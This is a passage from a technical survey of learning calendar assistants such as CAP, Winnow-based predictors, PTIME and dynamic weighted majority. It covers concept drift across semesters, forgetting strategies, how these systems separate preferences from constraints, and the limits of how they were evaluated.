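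His comparison with a plain version of ID3 avoids the problem with the features, because both programs used the same features and the same tree-growing code. Plain ID3, trained on all the earlier meetings, averaged 55 percent, ten points less than his own program. Some of that difference may come from tuning, since he adjusted how many recent meetings his program used and plain ID3 had no such setting. Plain ID3 still did slightly better than CAP, which surprised him because CAP was built to cope with changing habits. He suggested that details such as how a program chooses features or shortens its rules might be responsible.

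Decision trees themselves probably didn't limit CAP's accuracy, since they did as well on average as Winnow when the training meetings were better chosen. They also produce rules that a user can read, which Koychev considered important and thought Winnow was poorly suited to provide. Winnow's individual rules were readable too, but each suggestion comes from a vote of dozens or hundreds of them. A rule's weight also doesn't measure its accuracy, because the weight depends on how the other rules were voting at the time.

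### The ceiling itself

All these results raise the lower limit on the accuracy ceiling, but none gives an upper limit. The ceiling is at least about 76 percent for Mitchell's locations with Blum's features, and at least about 72 percent for the second user's. Nobody seems to have measured the ceiling for either calendar, whether by testing human secretaries or by asking which other slots would have been equally acceptable.

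It is hard to estimate an upper limit on accuracy from the records alone. A researcher could collect meetings with identical features and see how often the user made the most common choice, but few meetings match on every feature, and small groups make the user look more consistent than she is. If she picked at random from the same four slots for two meetings, she would pick the same slot a quarter of the time, which looks like 100 percent consistency, and different slots otherwise, which looks like 50 percent. The average is 62.5 percent, although no program could have predicted more than 25 percent of her choices.

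Testing people would be more informative. For example, researchers could give a secretary from another office the same records CAP had and ask her to predict the entries. If she got 80 percent right, the ceiling on accuracy would be at least about that high. A low score would prove little, because she might just be bad at the task.

To get an upper limit, the researcher has to go back to the secretary who made the original choices. She would schedule a sample of old meetings again, with the calendar as it was and everything she knew at the time, after enough months to have forgotten what she chose. If her chance of choosing value $y$ in a given situation is $p_y$, she will repeat her earlier choice with probability $\sum_y p_y^2$. The best possible predictor is right with probability $\max_y p_y$, and

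$$\sum_y p_y^2 \;\le\; \max_y p_y \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y p_y^2}$$

If she chooses Tuesday 70 percent of the time and Thursday 30 percent, she will agree with herself 58 percent of the time, and a program that always suggests Tuesday will be right 70 percent of the time. That is between the limits of 58 percent and 76 percent (the square root of 0.58). The limits also hold for averages over many meetings. If she repeated half of her start times, no program could have predicted more than about 71 percent of them, whatever features it used. Winnow, which predicted 53 percent of Mitchell's start times, could then have gained at most 18 points. If she repeated nine in ten, most of the remaining errors would be due to the program or to facts that nobody had recorded for it.

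## Following habits that change with the semester

For both faculty members whose calendars Mitchell and colleagues studied, CAP's accuracy fell around January, June and September and usually recovered afterward. At an American university, the spring semester, the summer and the fall semester begin at about those times.

Blum found the same pattern with Winnow. The larger dips in its accuracy at predicting the locations of Mitchell's meetings came roughly at semester boundaries. Winnow learned from each meeting immediately and didn't use CAP's window of 180 meetings, so CAP's way of learning can't fully explain the pattern.

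The dips in accuracy are consistent with drift, but drift may not have caused all of them. Kolter and Maloof (2007) warned in *Dynamic Weighted Majority* that accuracy can also fall and recover while a program is learning more about habits that never changed. In September, one seminar might move from Monday to Friday, and another might meet for the first time. CAP would get both wrong, but only the first mistake comes from outdated records, so forgetting old records can't help with the new seminar. Scoring predictions for new events separately would show how much of a dip those events caused.

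### Learning time and the stable period

According to Mitchell's group, the *learning time* of an assistant like CAP (how long it takes to collect enough examples to learn a habit reliably) must be shorter than the *stable period* (how long the habit lasts). For CAP, the learning time was a month or two and the stable period was about four months.

CAP met the condition, but only narrowly. In a four-month semester, the user gets three months of good suggestions if learning takes one month, but only two if it takes two. The summer leaves less time because June to September is only three months. Learning may also take longer then, because it depends on the number of examples rather than the number of days, and a faculty member may have fewer meetings.

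The condition also applies to each habit separately. Suppose that a program needs three sessions of a regular meeting to learn its new day.

| How often the meeting takes place | Sessions in four months | Wrong suggestions | Sessions left to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Every two weeks | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Monthly | 4 | 3 | 1 |

By the time the program has learned the day of the monthly meeting, the semester is nearly over.

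CAP's training window made it harder to learn new habits at the start of a semester, because it still contained meetings from the previous one. The window's 180 meetings covered about eleven weeks of Mitchell's calendar on average, but a busy user might have that many in two months. The table shows how much of the window would still come from the previous semester in each case.

| Time since the semester began | 180 meetings in two months | 180 meetings in eleven weeks |
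|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 77% | 82% |
| One month | 50% | 60% |
| Two months | 0% | 21% |

Even for the busy user, half the window is out of date a month into the new semester. The winter break doesn't help much, because the window holds a fixed number of meetings and few new ones occur over the break to replace the old ones.

A shorter window would clear faster but give the program less to learn from. Giannakopoulos and Palpanas (2012), in *Revisiting the Effect of History on Learning Performance*, analyzed this trade-off by imagining a servant who has to choose meals for a demanding lord. The lord's tastes change completely every $T$ days, and the servant remembers only the last $r$ days of reactions. Anything from before the latest change is useless to him. If $r$ is no longer than $T$, the average share of his memory that is still valid works out to

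$$1 - \frac{r}{2T}$$

If habits change every four months, on average 75 percent of a two-month memory is valid, compared with about 88 percent of a one-month memory. But a one-month memory would hold only about 90 of the busy user's meetings, and CAP needed some of those for testing. The better length depends on how much misleading examples reduce the learner's accuracy. Giannakopoulos and Palpanas proposed measuring this for each learner by adding errors to its training examples, then using the result to estimate its average accuracy with different memory lengths.

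The assumption that a change makes all earlier information useless is too pessimistic for a calendar, because some habits may outlast the change. A professor whose seminar has moved may still schedule an hour for each meeting with a graduate student. If a program discards all of last semester's meetings to remove the old seminar day, it also loses good evidence about how long the student meetings should be.

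### When a seminar moves from Monday to Friday

Suppose that a weekly seminar has met on Mondays for four semesters of fifteen sessions each, and then moves to Fridays.

A two-month window contains about nine sessions. A program that suggests the most common day among them keeps suggesting Monday until five of the nine are on Fridays. It therefore gets about five sessions wrong, a third of the semester's sessions.

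In Blum's programs, the specialist for this seminar uses only the last five sessions, so it switches to predicting Friday after three mistakes. Blum designed it partly to follow such changes. An older version of Winnow would have kept a separate weight for each possible day, and might have needed many more mistakes to lower Monday's weight enough.

The specialist's weight halves with each mistake, so after three mistakes it has an eighth of its original weight. Specialists with less information about the seminar may then outvote it for a while, so the whole program may need more than three weeks to adjust.

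A five-session memory is also slow to adapt to rare events. It needs three sessions to change its prediction, which takes three weeks for a weekly seminar but three months for a monthly one. The two-month window takes about a month in both cases, because it discards old meetings according to how many other meetings have taken place. The five-session memory keeps its advantage for rare events whose details don't change, so neither method is better for every kind of meeting.

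#### How a good record protects an outdated rule

CAP had another problem because it kept rules from earlier nights and ranked them by how often they had been right. When the seminar moves from Monday to Friday, the old Monday rule might have been right 59 times in 60. It would still rank above a new Friday rule that had been right 5 times in 6.

If CAP ranks rules by their raw success rates, the old rule still ranks first after ten straight errors, with a rate of $59/70$, or 84.3 percent. It loses first place only when an eleventh error lowers its rate to $59/71$, or 83.1 percent. By then, eleven of the semester's fifteen sessions have passed.

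This calculation assumes that the new rule's record stays the same. If the new rule also applies to each Friday session, its record will improve while the old rule's gets worse. If it first appears after five Fridays, with 5 successes in 6, then three Fridays later it has 8 in 9 (88.9 percent) and the old rule has 59 in 68 (86.8 percent). CAP then suggests Friday for the ninth session, which is still later than with the window alone.

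The correction that keeps a new rule from rising too fast after lucky successes makes this problem worse. Adding one success and one failure to each record changes the new rule's rate to 75 percent, and the old rule then needs 19 straight errors to fall below it. A program that ranks rules this way will either promote new rules too soon or keep using old ones for too long.

Giving recent results more weight would reduce the conflict. If CAP counted only the last ten times each rule applied, two errors would lower a perfect record to 80 percent, below the new rule's 83.3 percent.

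Lin and Hsu, in *Hierarchical Concept Learning for Personal Calendar Agents*, described a smoother version of this idea. Their agent suggests scheduling criteria, such as "no meetings in the morning", and keeps a number for each learned criterion. For a restriction, the number starts at 1 if the agent thinks the user allows a time and at −1 if it thinks she forbids it. When the user changes a suggested restriction, the agent updates the number as follows:

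$$r_{\text{new}} = \alpha R + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{old}}$$

Here $R$ is 1 or −1, depending on what the user entered, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a value of 1 becomes 0.6 after one correction, then 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18, so it takes four corrections to reverse what the agent has learned. It doesn't matter whether the criterion had been right ten times or a thousand times before. In simulations with randomly changed criteria, Lin and Hsu's agent adapted after about two to five corrections for restrictions and three to six for preferences.

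Keeping old rules may have helped CAP when an earlier habit returned. If the seminar goes back to Mondays the following fall, the old rule may still be on the list with a fairly good record, while a program that keeps only the last five sessions has to learn the day again.

#### Deleting the oldest case

The MIT agent deleted the oldest case whenever its memory was full. Maes and Kozierok designed it this way partly to save space and partly so that it would adapt to changing habits. They planned to look into better ways of forgetting.

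The weakness of this method is that the agent forgets nothing until its memory is full. If the memory holds 500 cases and the adviser gets ten invitations a week, the agent deletes nothing for almost a year, and until then it gives recent cases no extra weight. Suppose she used to accept student meetings on Monday afternoons but has decided to keep those afternoons for writing. Twenty old acceptances and three recent refusals might be equally close to the next invitation. The agent consults only five of these cases, so its prediction depends on which five it picks. If it picked the newest first, it would predict a refusal.

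The agent could handle a change in her teaching schedule better. A new class on Monday afternoons appears in her calendar as a conflict, and the agent's features included conflicts. Its old cases of invitations that clashed with classes then give the right prediction, even though she has never taught on Mondays before. Her habit of declining meetings during class hasn't changed, so only a program without the conflict feature would detect drift.

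Kozierok and Maes also wanted to test whether old cases should lose influence gradually instead of disappearing all at once. Suppose each seminar session's weight halves every four weeks. Four weeks after the move, the Monday and Friday sessions have almost equal total weight, and after the fifth Friday the program will suggest Friday. This is no faster than the two-month window, but it helps with rare events. A funder's visit from a year ago has lost nearly all its weight, but it still determines the prediction if it's the only similar case in memory.

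### Adding and removing whole learners

All these methods decide how long to keep a meeting or a rule. Kolter and Maloof instead had their program keep several complete learners that had started at different times. In *dynamic weighted majority*, the program begins with one learner, which has a weight of 1, and goes through these steps for each meeting:

1. Ask every learner for a prediction, and suggest the value with the highest total weight.
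2. Halve the weight of each learner that was wrong, then scale all the weights so that the largest is 1.
3. Remove any learner whose weight has fallen below a threshold, such as 0.01.
4. If the program's suggestion was wrong, add a new learner with a weight of 1.
5. Train all the learners on the meeting.

A new learner knows nothing about earlier meetings, so outdated ones can't mislead it. The old learners stay as long as they are useful.

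Kolter and Maloof gave an example in which twenty old learners, each with a weight of 1, all become wrong at once. The table shows the total weights after each mistake, assuming new learners pick up the change immediately.

| Mistakes since the change | Old learners | New learners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

After three mistakes, the three new learners can outvote the twenty old ones. If all votes were equal and the program replaced one learner at a time, it would have to replace more than half of the learners before the new ones could outvote the old.

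The researchers tested the method on an artificial task in which the correct rule changed twice in 120 steps, from "red and small" to "green or a circle" and then to "medium or large". By the end of each 40-step period, the program was almost as accurate as a learner that the researchers had restarted each time the rule changed.

#### A small gain on Mitchell's calendar

Kolter and Maloof used a simple learner called *naive Bayes* in their test on Mitchell's 1,685 meetings. It counts how often each feature value has occurred with each choice, then combines the probabilities as if the features were independent. Used alone, it never discards old counts. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for naive Bayes alone and for dynamic weighted majority, which used many copies of it.

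| Field | One learner that never forgets | Dynamic weighted majority | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 62.1 | 65.7 | 3.6 |
| Duration | 62.4 | 64.4 | 2.1 |
| Start time | 32.4 | 38.1 | 5.7 |
| Day of week | 51.2 | 51.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | 52.0 | 54.9 | 2.8 |

(The gains come from the unrounded percentages.)

Predictions of start times improved the most. The result for the day of the week is surprising, since moving a seminar to another day is an obvious example of drift.

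The average gain is small for a method designed to follow changes. The program that produced it was also about as accurate as CAP, which averaged 53 percent, and less accurate than Blum's Weighted Majority, which averaged 57 percent on the same features.

Kolter and Maloof suspected that naive Bayes caused the difference from Blum's program. CAP's features overlap. For example, "single attendee: yes" and "number of attendees: 1" record the same fact, but naive Bayes counts them as separate evidence. Blum's experts look at pairs of features together, so the overlap affects them less. If this explanation is right, restarting the learner would do little to fix the double counting, because every new copy would do it too.

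This explains why the program's accuracy was low, but it doesn't fully explain why forgetting added so little. Part of the answer may be that there wasn't much to gain. Suppose that drift lowers accuracy by 15 points for a month after each of the year's three boundaries. A program that followed every change perfectly would then raise its average for the year by only

$$15 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 3.75 \text{ points}$$

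Nobody has published the size and length of the dips in a form that would settle this, but short dips, even deep ones, have a modest effect on a two-year average.

Another drawback of starting over is that when the seminar moves, a new learner has to learn the days of all the other meetings too, although most of them may not have changed. An old learner that still predicts those days correctly loses weight because it was wrong about the seminar.

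The program also creates new learners after ordinary mistakes. It was wrong about 45 percent of the time, so it would have created roughly 760 learners per field over the two years, most of them probably when no habit had changed. In another of Kolter and Maloof's tests, adding random errors to 10 percent of the examples made the program create more learners. Letting it add and remove learners only at every tenth or fiftieth meeting lowered its average accuracy on the calendar to 54.1 and 52.8 percent, respectively.

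Dynamic weighted majority worked far better at predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would go up or down. It was right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent for a single naive Bayes learner. There were 45,312 examples, one every half hour, so a new learner got 180 of them in less than four days. Mitchell's calendar took about eleven weeks to produce as many. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tasks differ in other ways, but it fits the condition about learning time, since starting again takes less time when new examples arrive quickly.

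Koychev's ten-point gain over plain ID3 suggests that a better method of forgetting could help more on the calendar, even if some of the gain came from tuning. Keeping only the older meetings that fit the recent pattern makes sense when the semester changes, because a program can drop the old Monday seminars without losing the meetings with students.

#### Forgetting only after a change

A program could also wait for evidence of a change before it forgets anything. *Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) describes a program with two learners, one with a long memory and one that learns only from a short recent window. The program uses the long-memory learner's predictions because they are normally better. If the short-memory learner starts doing better, something has probably changed, and the program replaces the long-memory learner. Bach and Maloof tested this method on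 five tasks, including meeting scheduling, and reported that it did as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory, including dynamic weighted majority.

A week of unusual meetings could cause a false alarm by making the short-memory learner look better by chance. *DriftSurf*, a later paper on the subject, explains that discarding a long-trained model and still-relevant data after a false alarm can greatly reduce accuracy. Many of a calendar program's suggestions are wrong even when the user's habits are steady, so the program would need quite a few meetings to tell a real change from chance, and part of the semester would pass in the meantime.

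The exact method may matter less than having some way to forget. Maloof (2010), in *The AQ Methods for Concept Drift*, compared many programs on the artificial test with colors, shapes and sizes, where a perfect score is 1. After the first change, dynamic weighted majority with decision trees scored 0.882, and programs based on a rule learner called AQ11 scored 0.875. An AQ11 program with an adjustable window had the best score over the whole test, 0.898. These differences are small, but a test with three features can't show how the methods would handle a calendar.

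### What changed and what stayed the same

Weighted Majority could discard its poor experts with almost no loss of accuracy if it waited long enough before doing so. Blum took this as evidence that the important features stayed much the same from semester to semester. Each expert stood for one pair of features, so if different features had become important each semester, the program should have needed some of the discarded experts later and become less accurate without them.

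Blum therefore inferred that the important features stayed the same while the values they predicted changed. A seminar's name helps predict its time and room in every semester, but the time and room may differ from one semester to the next.

The evidence is indirect. Several pairs of features can carry much the same information, so the remaining experts may have made up for a discarded one. The program may also have lost accuracy when it discarded experts too early because some features became more useful later. Still, the inference fits expectations for a university, where people continue to organize their weeks around seminars, courses and group meetings even when the timetable changes.

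If Blum is right, a program should use a long history to decide which features matter, but only recent meetings to decide what they predict. In his own programs, the weights reflected the whole history of the calendar, while each expert's predictions came from the last five relevant meetings. CAP learned both from the same 180 meetings every night. At the start of a semester, it could stop treating the seminar's name as relevant just because its window mixed Monday and Friday sessions.

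A decision-tree program can also look for the particular habits that have changed. Kolter and Maloof described a system by Michaela Black and Ray Hickey, called CD3, that used ID3 and added one feature to every example, marking it as new or old. If nothing has changed, this feature is useless and ID3 ignores it. If the seminar has moved, the tree will test the seminar's name and then whether the session is new, which gives two rules:

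- If it is this seminar and the session is old, then Monday.
- If it is this seminar and the session is new, then Friday.

The program keeps the second rule, removes its condition about newness, and uses the first rule to find and delete outdated examples. It leaves rules about students unchanged if they don't include that condition. CAP already turned its trees into rules, so this method would have suited it well, but a tree still needs a few Friday sessions before it can find the difference.

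### Learning a new semester faster

Better forgetting removes misleading examples, but it doesn't supply new ones. Mitchell's group proposed two ways to shorten the learning time itself.

The first was to learn abstractions that last longer than a semester. "The AI seminar meets in room 5409" may be wrong by January, but "sessions of one seminar share a room" will probably still be true. In the new semester, a program that has learned the abstraction can predict the room for the other fourteen sessions from a single one.

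CAP's rules couldn't easily express a habit like holding a seminar in the same room as its previous session, because each rule gave a fixed value, such as a particular room. One solution would be to add a feature for the previous session's room and allow rules that copy it. The program could then learn from several semesters of data that copying works for seminars but perhaps not for meetings with students, who may come to the office one week and the lab the next.

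Copying the last session makes a program more sensitive to exceptions. If the seminar uses a different room for one week, the program gets that session wrong and the next one too, because it copies the temporary room. A memory of five sessions gets only the exception wrong. With $m$ separate exceptions in a semester, copying makes $1 + 2m$ mistakes and the five-session memory makes $3 + m$. Copying therefore makes fewer mistakes when there are fewer than two exceptions, the methods tie at two, and the five-session memory makes fewer when there are more.

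Categories can also stay useful when the semester changes. In Lin and Hsu's agent, users arrange their activities in a hierarchy. Swimming and jogging might both belong to "exercise", which belongs to "leisure". Lin and Hsu modified ID3 so that it splits activities into the broadest categories first and uses narrower ones only if necessary. If a user likes to swim in the afternoon, the agent can suggest an afternoon for jogging before she has scheduled a jog. A similar hierarchy of seminars could help an assistant schedule a seminar that is new in September.

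In tests on two users' scheduling criteria, the modified method predicted one user's preferences about the order of activities with 94.4 percent accuracy, compared with 80.9 percent for ordinary ID3. In the other eleven comparisons, the difference was less than five points, and ID3 was very slightly better in two of them. Lin and Hsu generated the training examples from criteria the users supplied and added random errors, so the high scores don't show how well the agent would predict actual meetings. The user also has to build the hierarchy, which is the kind of extra work a learning apprentice is supposed to avoid.

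The second proposal from Mitchell's group was to pool data from several users. If ten members of a department attend the same seminar, their calendars will contain ten records of its new day and room after a single session. An assistant could suggest the right room to the tenth person once the other nine have entered it.

Ten records of one session are less informative than records of ten sessions, though. If the seminar met on a Friday only because Monday was a holiday, all ten records are misleading in the same way. Pooling lets the program detect quickly what happened this week, but it still needs data from later weeks to determine whether the change will last.

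Pooling users' records is also riskier for personal choices than for facts about shared events. A seminar has the same room for everyone, but one professor may give students half an hour and her colleague an hour. A program that pooled the two professors' meetings would learn faster but might suggest the wrong length to both. It could start a new user with the department's usual length and rely more on her own meetings as they accumulate. For a seminar's room, it should probably keep using everyone's records, since a colleague may be the one who enters the next change.

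## Telling a preference from a habit

A professor meets her doctoral student at 8:30 every Friday morning in the fall semester. She may like to start early, her ten o'clock class may leave no other gap that day, or the student may have asked for 8:30 because he has a train to catch. The *habit* is the regular meeting. A *preference* is what she would choose if nothing limited her choice, and a *constraint* is something that does limit it, such as a class or another person's demand. CAP and the MIT agent recorded the habit without the reason for it.

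The reason matters once her Friday class moves to another day.

| Reason for meeting at 8:30 | Likely behavior after the class moves |
|---|---|
| She likes early mornings | She stays at 8:30 and would welcome early meetings on other days |
| Her class left no other gap | She moves the meeting to later on Friday |
| The student has a train to catch | She stays at 8:30 for him, but not for anyone else |

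Until then all three reasons predict the same meeting, so a longer record of Friday meetings doesn't help to tell them apart. Her other meetings might help, because if she also sees visitors at 8:30 on days without a class, she probably likes early mornings. An accuracy score won't reveal the problem, because a program that suggests 8:30 all semester is right every week. Facts missing from the record often limit accuracy, but this one doesn't lower it until the timetable changes.

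Lin and Hsu criticized both American assistants for learning from scheduled times. They argued that a scheduled time is a compromise with other people and their calendars, so it may not be the time the user prefers. It may also be too specific. If someone who likes to meet John in the afternoon happens to have met him on several Wednesdays, a program may infer that she prefers Wednesday afternoons.

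The claim that the scheduled time is unpredictable for any single user went too far, since Blum's program got more than half of the start times right from one person's records. CAP also only had to predict what the secretary would type, and a lasting constraint is as useful for that as a preference. Confusing the two mattered more for the MIT agent, which rated slots for group meetings. If a professor had always accepted 8:30 because she had no choice, the agent's ratings would wrongly indicate to the other agents that she liked that time.

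### Telling the agent about a change

Because preferences for particular times change more often than general ones, Kozierok and Maes planned to let the user tell the agent that parts of her recent behavior were no longer predictive. They didn't describe how the agent would act on this.

Telling a preference from a habit is hard because each stored case mixes temporary and lasting information. The professor's acceptance of a student's 8:30 invitation is evidence both about her willingness to meet at 8:30 and about how readily she makes time for that student. Deleting all the fall cases would lose both kinds of evidence. The agent could instead blank out the day and hour in those cases and keep everything else.

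The professor usually knows her spring timetable in December, but a program that learns only by watching her has to make several mistakes in January before it adjusts. She could tell it about the change in advance, but she would have to remember to do so, and "ignore my old Fridays" doesn't specify what she wants to do with the new ones.

### Training with made-up cases

A user could supply that missing information with a hypothetical example. Maes and Kozierok's illustration comes from their e-mail agent, where the user makes up a message, specifies only the sender, and drags it into a folder. The agent stores this as a case with wildcards for the unspecified features, so it matches any message from that sender. In the calendar program, the professor could make up an invitation for a Friday morning, leave the rest open, and decline it. The agent would then have an example of a preference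 she hadn't yet had occasion to act on.

Maes and Kozierok hadn't settled how much such a case should count. Closer cases carry more weight. If wildcards add nothing to the distance, every Friday morning invitation is at distance zero from the made-up case, which then outweighs any number of real ones. The agent would predict that the professor will refuse even the head of her department. If each wildcard adds to the distance, the made-up case might end up at distance 3. Its score would be $\tfrac13$, and four real acceptances at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5 would outweigh it with a combined score of about 1.28. The distance added for each wildcard, which the user never sees, could therefore determine whether the lesson works as an unbreakable rule or a weak hint.

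A single made-up refusal can have little effect on the statistics behind the distances. If the agent remembers forty acceptances on Friday mornings, adding one refusal raises the share of refusals from zero to only about 2 percent.

Kozierok was writing a separate memo on how to store both defaults and strict rules as cases. The user should probably choose each time whether a preference is a default or a rule, since only she knows whether "no Friday mornings" has exceptions.

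### When an accepted suggestion becomes evidence

A program's suggestions can also change the record it learns from. Kozierok and Maes's agent treated an accepted suggestion like a decision the user had made independently. A user who accepts a tolerable suggestion to save effort therefore adds a case in its favor and makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

Suppose that an adviser, left to herself, would hold 70 percent of her student meetings on Thursdays and 30 percent on Tuesdays. Her program suggests Tuesday because of a class she no longer teaches. When she would rather have Thursday, she corrects the suggestion half the time and lets it stand the other half. The share of Tuesdays in her new records is

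$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

The program has new evidence that the adviser prefers Tuesdays. If it had started by suggesting Thursday, she would have produced a record with 85 percent Thursdays.

More generally, let $p$ be the chance that she would have picked the suggested day anyway, and $a$ the chance that she accepts it when she wouldn't have. The recorded share is $p + (1-p)\,a$. With two possible days, a program that suggests the more common one will stay with the wrong day if

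$$a > \frac{0.5 - p}{1 - p}$$

This adviser only has to let about 29 percent of the unwanted suggestions stand for the program to keep a habit going after the constraint behind it has disappeared.

The loop is harmless if she doesn't care which day she gets. It is more serious in an agent that acts by itself, because each suggestion she accepts can also raise the agent's confidence, perhaps past the threshold for acting without asking. The MIT agent added its automatic actions to its memory only after the user had approved them. Maes and Kozierok didn't say whether an uncorrected entry in the agent's report counted as approved.

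Neither project measured whether the system's suggestions influenced the choices it learned from. The MIT simulation couldn't, because its replies were scripted and suggestions could not change them. At Carnegie Mellon, the secretary saw suggestions, but the published scores came from replays.

A program could at least record whether a suggestion was on the screen when the user decided, and give an accepted suggestion less weight than a choice she made unprompted. An override should get full weight because she made the effort to change the suggestion. But the program shouldn't learn from overrides alone, because many acceptances reflect real preferences.

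### Learning which meeting to move

Later researchers tried to separate preferences from constraints by using information a program already had about the user's situation. Oh and Smith did this at Carnegie Mellon in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences* (2005). They worked on CMRadar, a system in which each person's agent negotiates meeting times with other people's agents, and started from the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. The user didn't have to answer any questions, although the program could start from a rough statement, such as that she was a morning person. The program did need everyone's rank in the organization.

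To learn which hours the user liked, the program counted votes. When she proposed a time for a new meeting, that time received

$$1 - \frac{\text{occupied slots}}{\text{total slots}}$$

of a vote. A proposal counts 0.75 if her calendar is a quarter full but only 0.1 if it is nine-tenths full, because a busy person may be proposing the only hour she has left. Refusing an hour that was free counted as a full vote against it. For confirmed meetings, the program also took account of who had called them, on the assumption that people show their real preferences more when dealing with someone of lower rank.

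These discounts are sensible but crude. A professor whose week is a quarter full may still have only one free hour on Friday, and if the meeting has to be on Friday, she will propose that hour whether or not she likes it. It would be better to compare the hour she proposes only with the other hours she could have offered. Neither method would detect a constraint that isn't in the calendar, such as having to collect a child from school.

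Oh and Smith tested the votes in a simulated organization of four people. They scheduled the same new series of meetings using learned, true and random preferences, then scored the calendars by the true preferences. Their diagrams show these preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. The learned preferences did significantly better than random ones, and scored within 0.04 of the true preferences at the 95 percent confidence level.

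Their other experiment concerned *bumping*, which means canceling or moving an existing meeting to make room for a new one. A bump is unusually informative because the program has a record of the other meetings the user could have moved. If she has six meetings and bumps one, the program infers that the bumped meeting matters less to her than the new one and no more than any of the other five. It learns from many such comparisons which of two meetings she would rather give up.

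The simulated user ranked meetings by a weighted sum of their features, which the program couldn't see. After 10 to 15 bumping decisions, the two best learning methods picked exactly the right meeting more than 90 percent of the time in a test with 35 decisions. Counting choices that were nearly as good raised this above 95 percent. Decision trees, the method CAP used, did worse. In a run with five features, they got about 20 percent of the comparisons wrong, while the best methods got less than 10 percent wrong.

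Learning from so few decisions is impressive when CAP needed weeks of meetings, but the task was much easier. The simulated user was consistent, and Oh and Smith gave the program the value she placed on each feature, so it only had to learn how to combine those values. A real user may also bump whichever meeting is easiest to move. A professor might postpone a talk with her doctoral student rather than a budget review with five outsiders, even if she cares more about the thesis.

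### Warning users who break their own rules

With Lin and Hsu's agent, from National Taiwan University, users first wrote down their scheduling criteria and marked each one as a restriction, which must hold, or a preference, which can be overridden. "No subway trips at 2 a.m." is a restriction because the trains have stopped running. "Meetings in the afternoon" is a preference, rated on a scale from "highly preferred" to "highly disliked". The agent inferred general patterns from these statements and suggested criteria for new activities, so users didn't have to enter everything again.

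Its test scores of 86 to 99 percent show that it could generalize from what two users had written, but not that the users had described themselves accurately.

Lin and Hsu had doubts about that too. They cited psychological research in which people preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. The agent therefore compared each stated preference with the actual calendar. Whenever the user scheduled an activity to which the preference applied, it updated a violation frequency:

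$$v_{\text{new}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{old}}$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the calendar violates the preference and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is again the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, four violations in a row raise the frequency from 0 to 0.59. When the frequency gets too high, the agent suggests that the user ignore the preference.

Lin and Hsu had in mind a user who calls an hour highly disliked but keeps scheduling things in it when other hours are free. But the formula doesn't check whether other hours were free. If a professor hates early mornings but has a coauthor who can meet only at 8:30, the agent would advise her to forget her dislike, even though it hasn't changed. Counting only the violations she could have avoided would fix this, as long as the agent has the coauthor's availability. They reported no test of the warnings.

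### Asking first and watching afterward

PTIME, a calendar assistant from the research institute SRI International, asked the user for her preferences and then revised them based on her choices. It was part of CALO, a large project funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to build an office assistant that learns.

*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) focuses on requests that can't be fully met. If Alice wants ninety minutes with Bob and Chris on Tuesday afternoon and they have no such slot, she might take sixty minutes that afternoon or the full ninety in the morning. The team first interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI. These people considered much the same factors but differed considerably in how much each one mattered to them, which is some evidence for the early projects' assumption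 that an assistant has to be personal.

PTIME asked each new user to sort seven criteria, such as time, duration, location and participants, into four groups by importance. She could skip any question. It also asked about each meeting, and she could type requests such as "tues afternoon" or "prefer 3pm". It then rated every possible schedule by how well it satisfied the criteria:

$$F = \sum_i a_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} a_{ij} \min(z_i, z_j)$$

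The number $z_i$ is how well the schedule meets criterion $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The second sum lets two criteria matter in combination. With seven criteria, there are 28 weights to determine.

Suppose Alice cares only about time and duration, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.5 for the two together. A schedule at the perfect time but far too short ($z$ values of 1 and 0.2) scores 0.44. One that is fairly good on both counts (0.6 and 0.6) scores 0.60, so it ranks higher. A weighted sum of the two criteria, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, would instead rank the first schedule higher, at 0.64 to 0.60.

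PTIME typically showed about ten schedules, according to Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*. It deliberately included some that differed from its favorites, which gave the user a chance to reveal a preference the program hadn't guessed. It treated the one she picked as better than the others and learned a second set of weights from such choices. The final rating combined the two:

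$$F' = \alpha F_{\text{stated}} + (1-\alpha) F_{\text{learned}}$$

Over time $\alpha$ shrinks, so Alice's choices gradually replace her statements. This makes sense for trade-offs that come up often. But she might say that having everyone present matters most to her, then go months without a request that would exclude anyone. Her statement would lose influence even though none of her choices had contradicted it.

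### What PTIME's tests could and couldn't show

Users were satisfied with PTIME, but Berry and colleagues couldn't show that its model of users' preferences was the reason. The preferences people stated correlated only weakly with their "true" ones. The tests with people didn't show that stated preferences worked better than random ones. They also didn't show that learning from choices led to the user's real preferences, although it did in artificial experiments.

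One reason was that an acceptable schedule was usually among the first three on the list, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also suspected that people took the first acceptable schedule instead of looking for the best. If so, PTIME was learning partly from the order of its own list and so reinforcing that order. Showing more options would have reduced this effect but not removed it. The study had few subjects and little data, so the results don't show that asking and learning were useless either.

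CALO also had a yearly test that tried to measure learning by comparing the system with a version from which the evaluators had removed everything it had learned. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure and its flaws. Participants used CALO for a week in a special office. An independent evaluator then chose questions from a list of about 60 on time management, nine of them for PTIME in the project's second year, and made three versions of each. For one question, the program had to rank several times by how well they suited a meeting. Where the right answer was a matter of opinion, a person decided it afterward.

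For rankings, the score was $2(\tau + 1)$, where $\tau$ measures agreement with the correct order from −1 to 1. An answer unrelated to the correct order has a $\tau$ of 0 and still earns two points out of four. A program could also score well on multiple-choice questions without learning anything. With two possible answers, a program that always gives the first has a three-in-eight chance of being right on exactly two of the three versions, which would earn it 67 percent, more than the target for the version that had learned.

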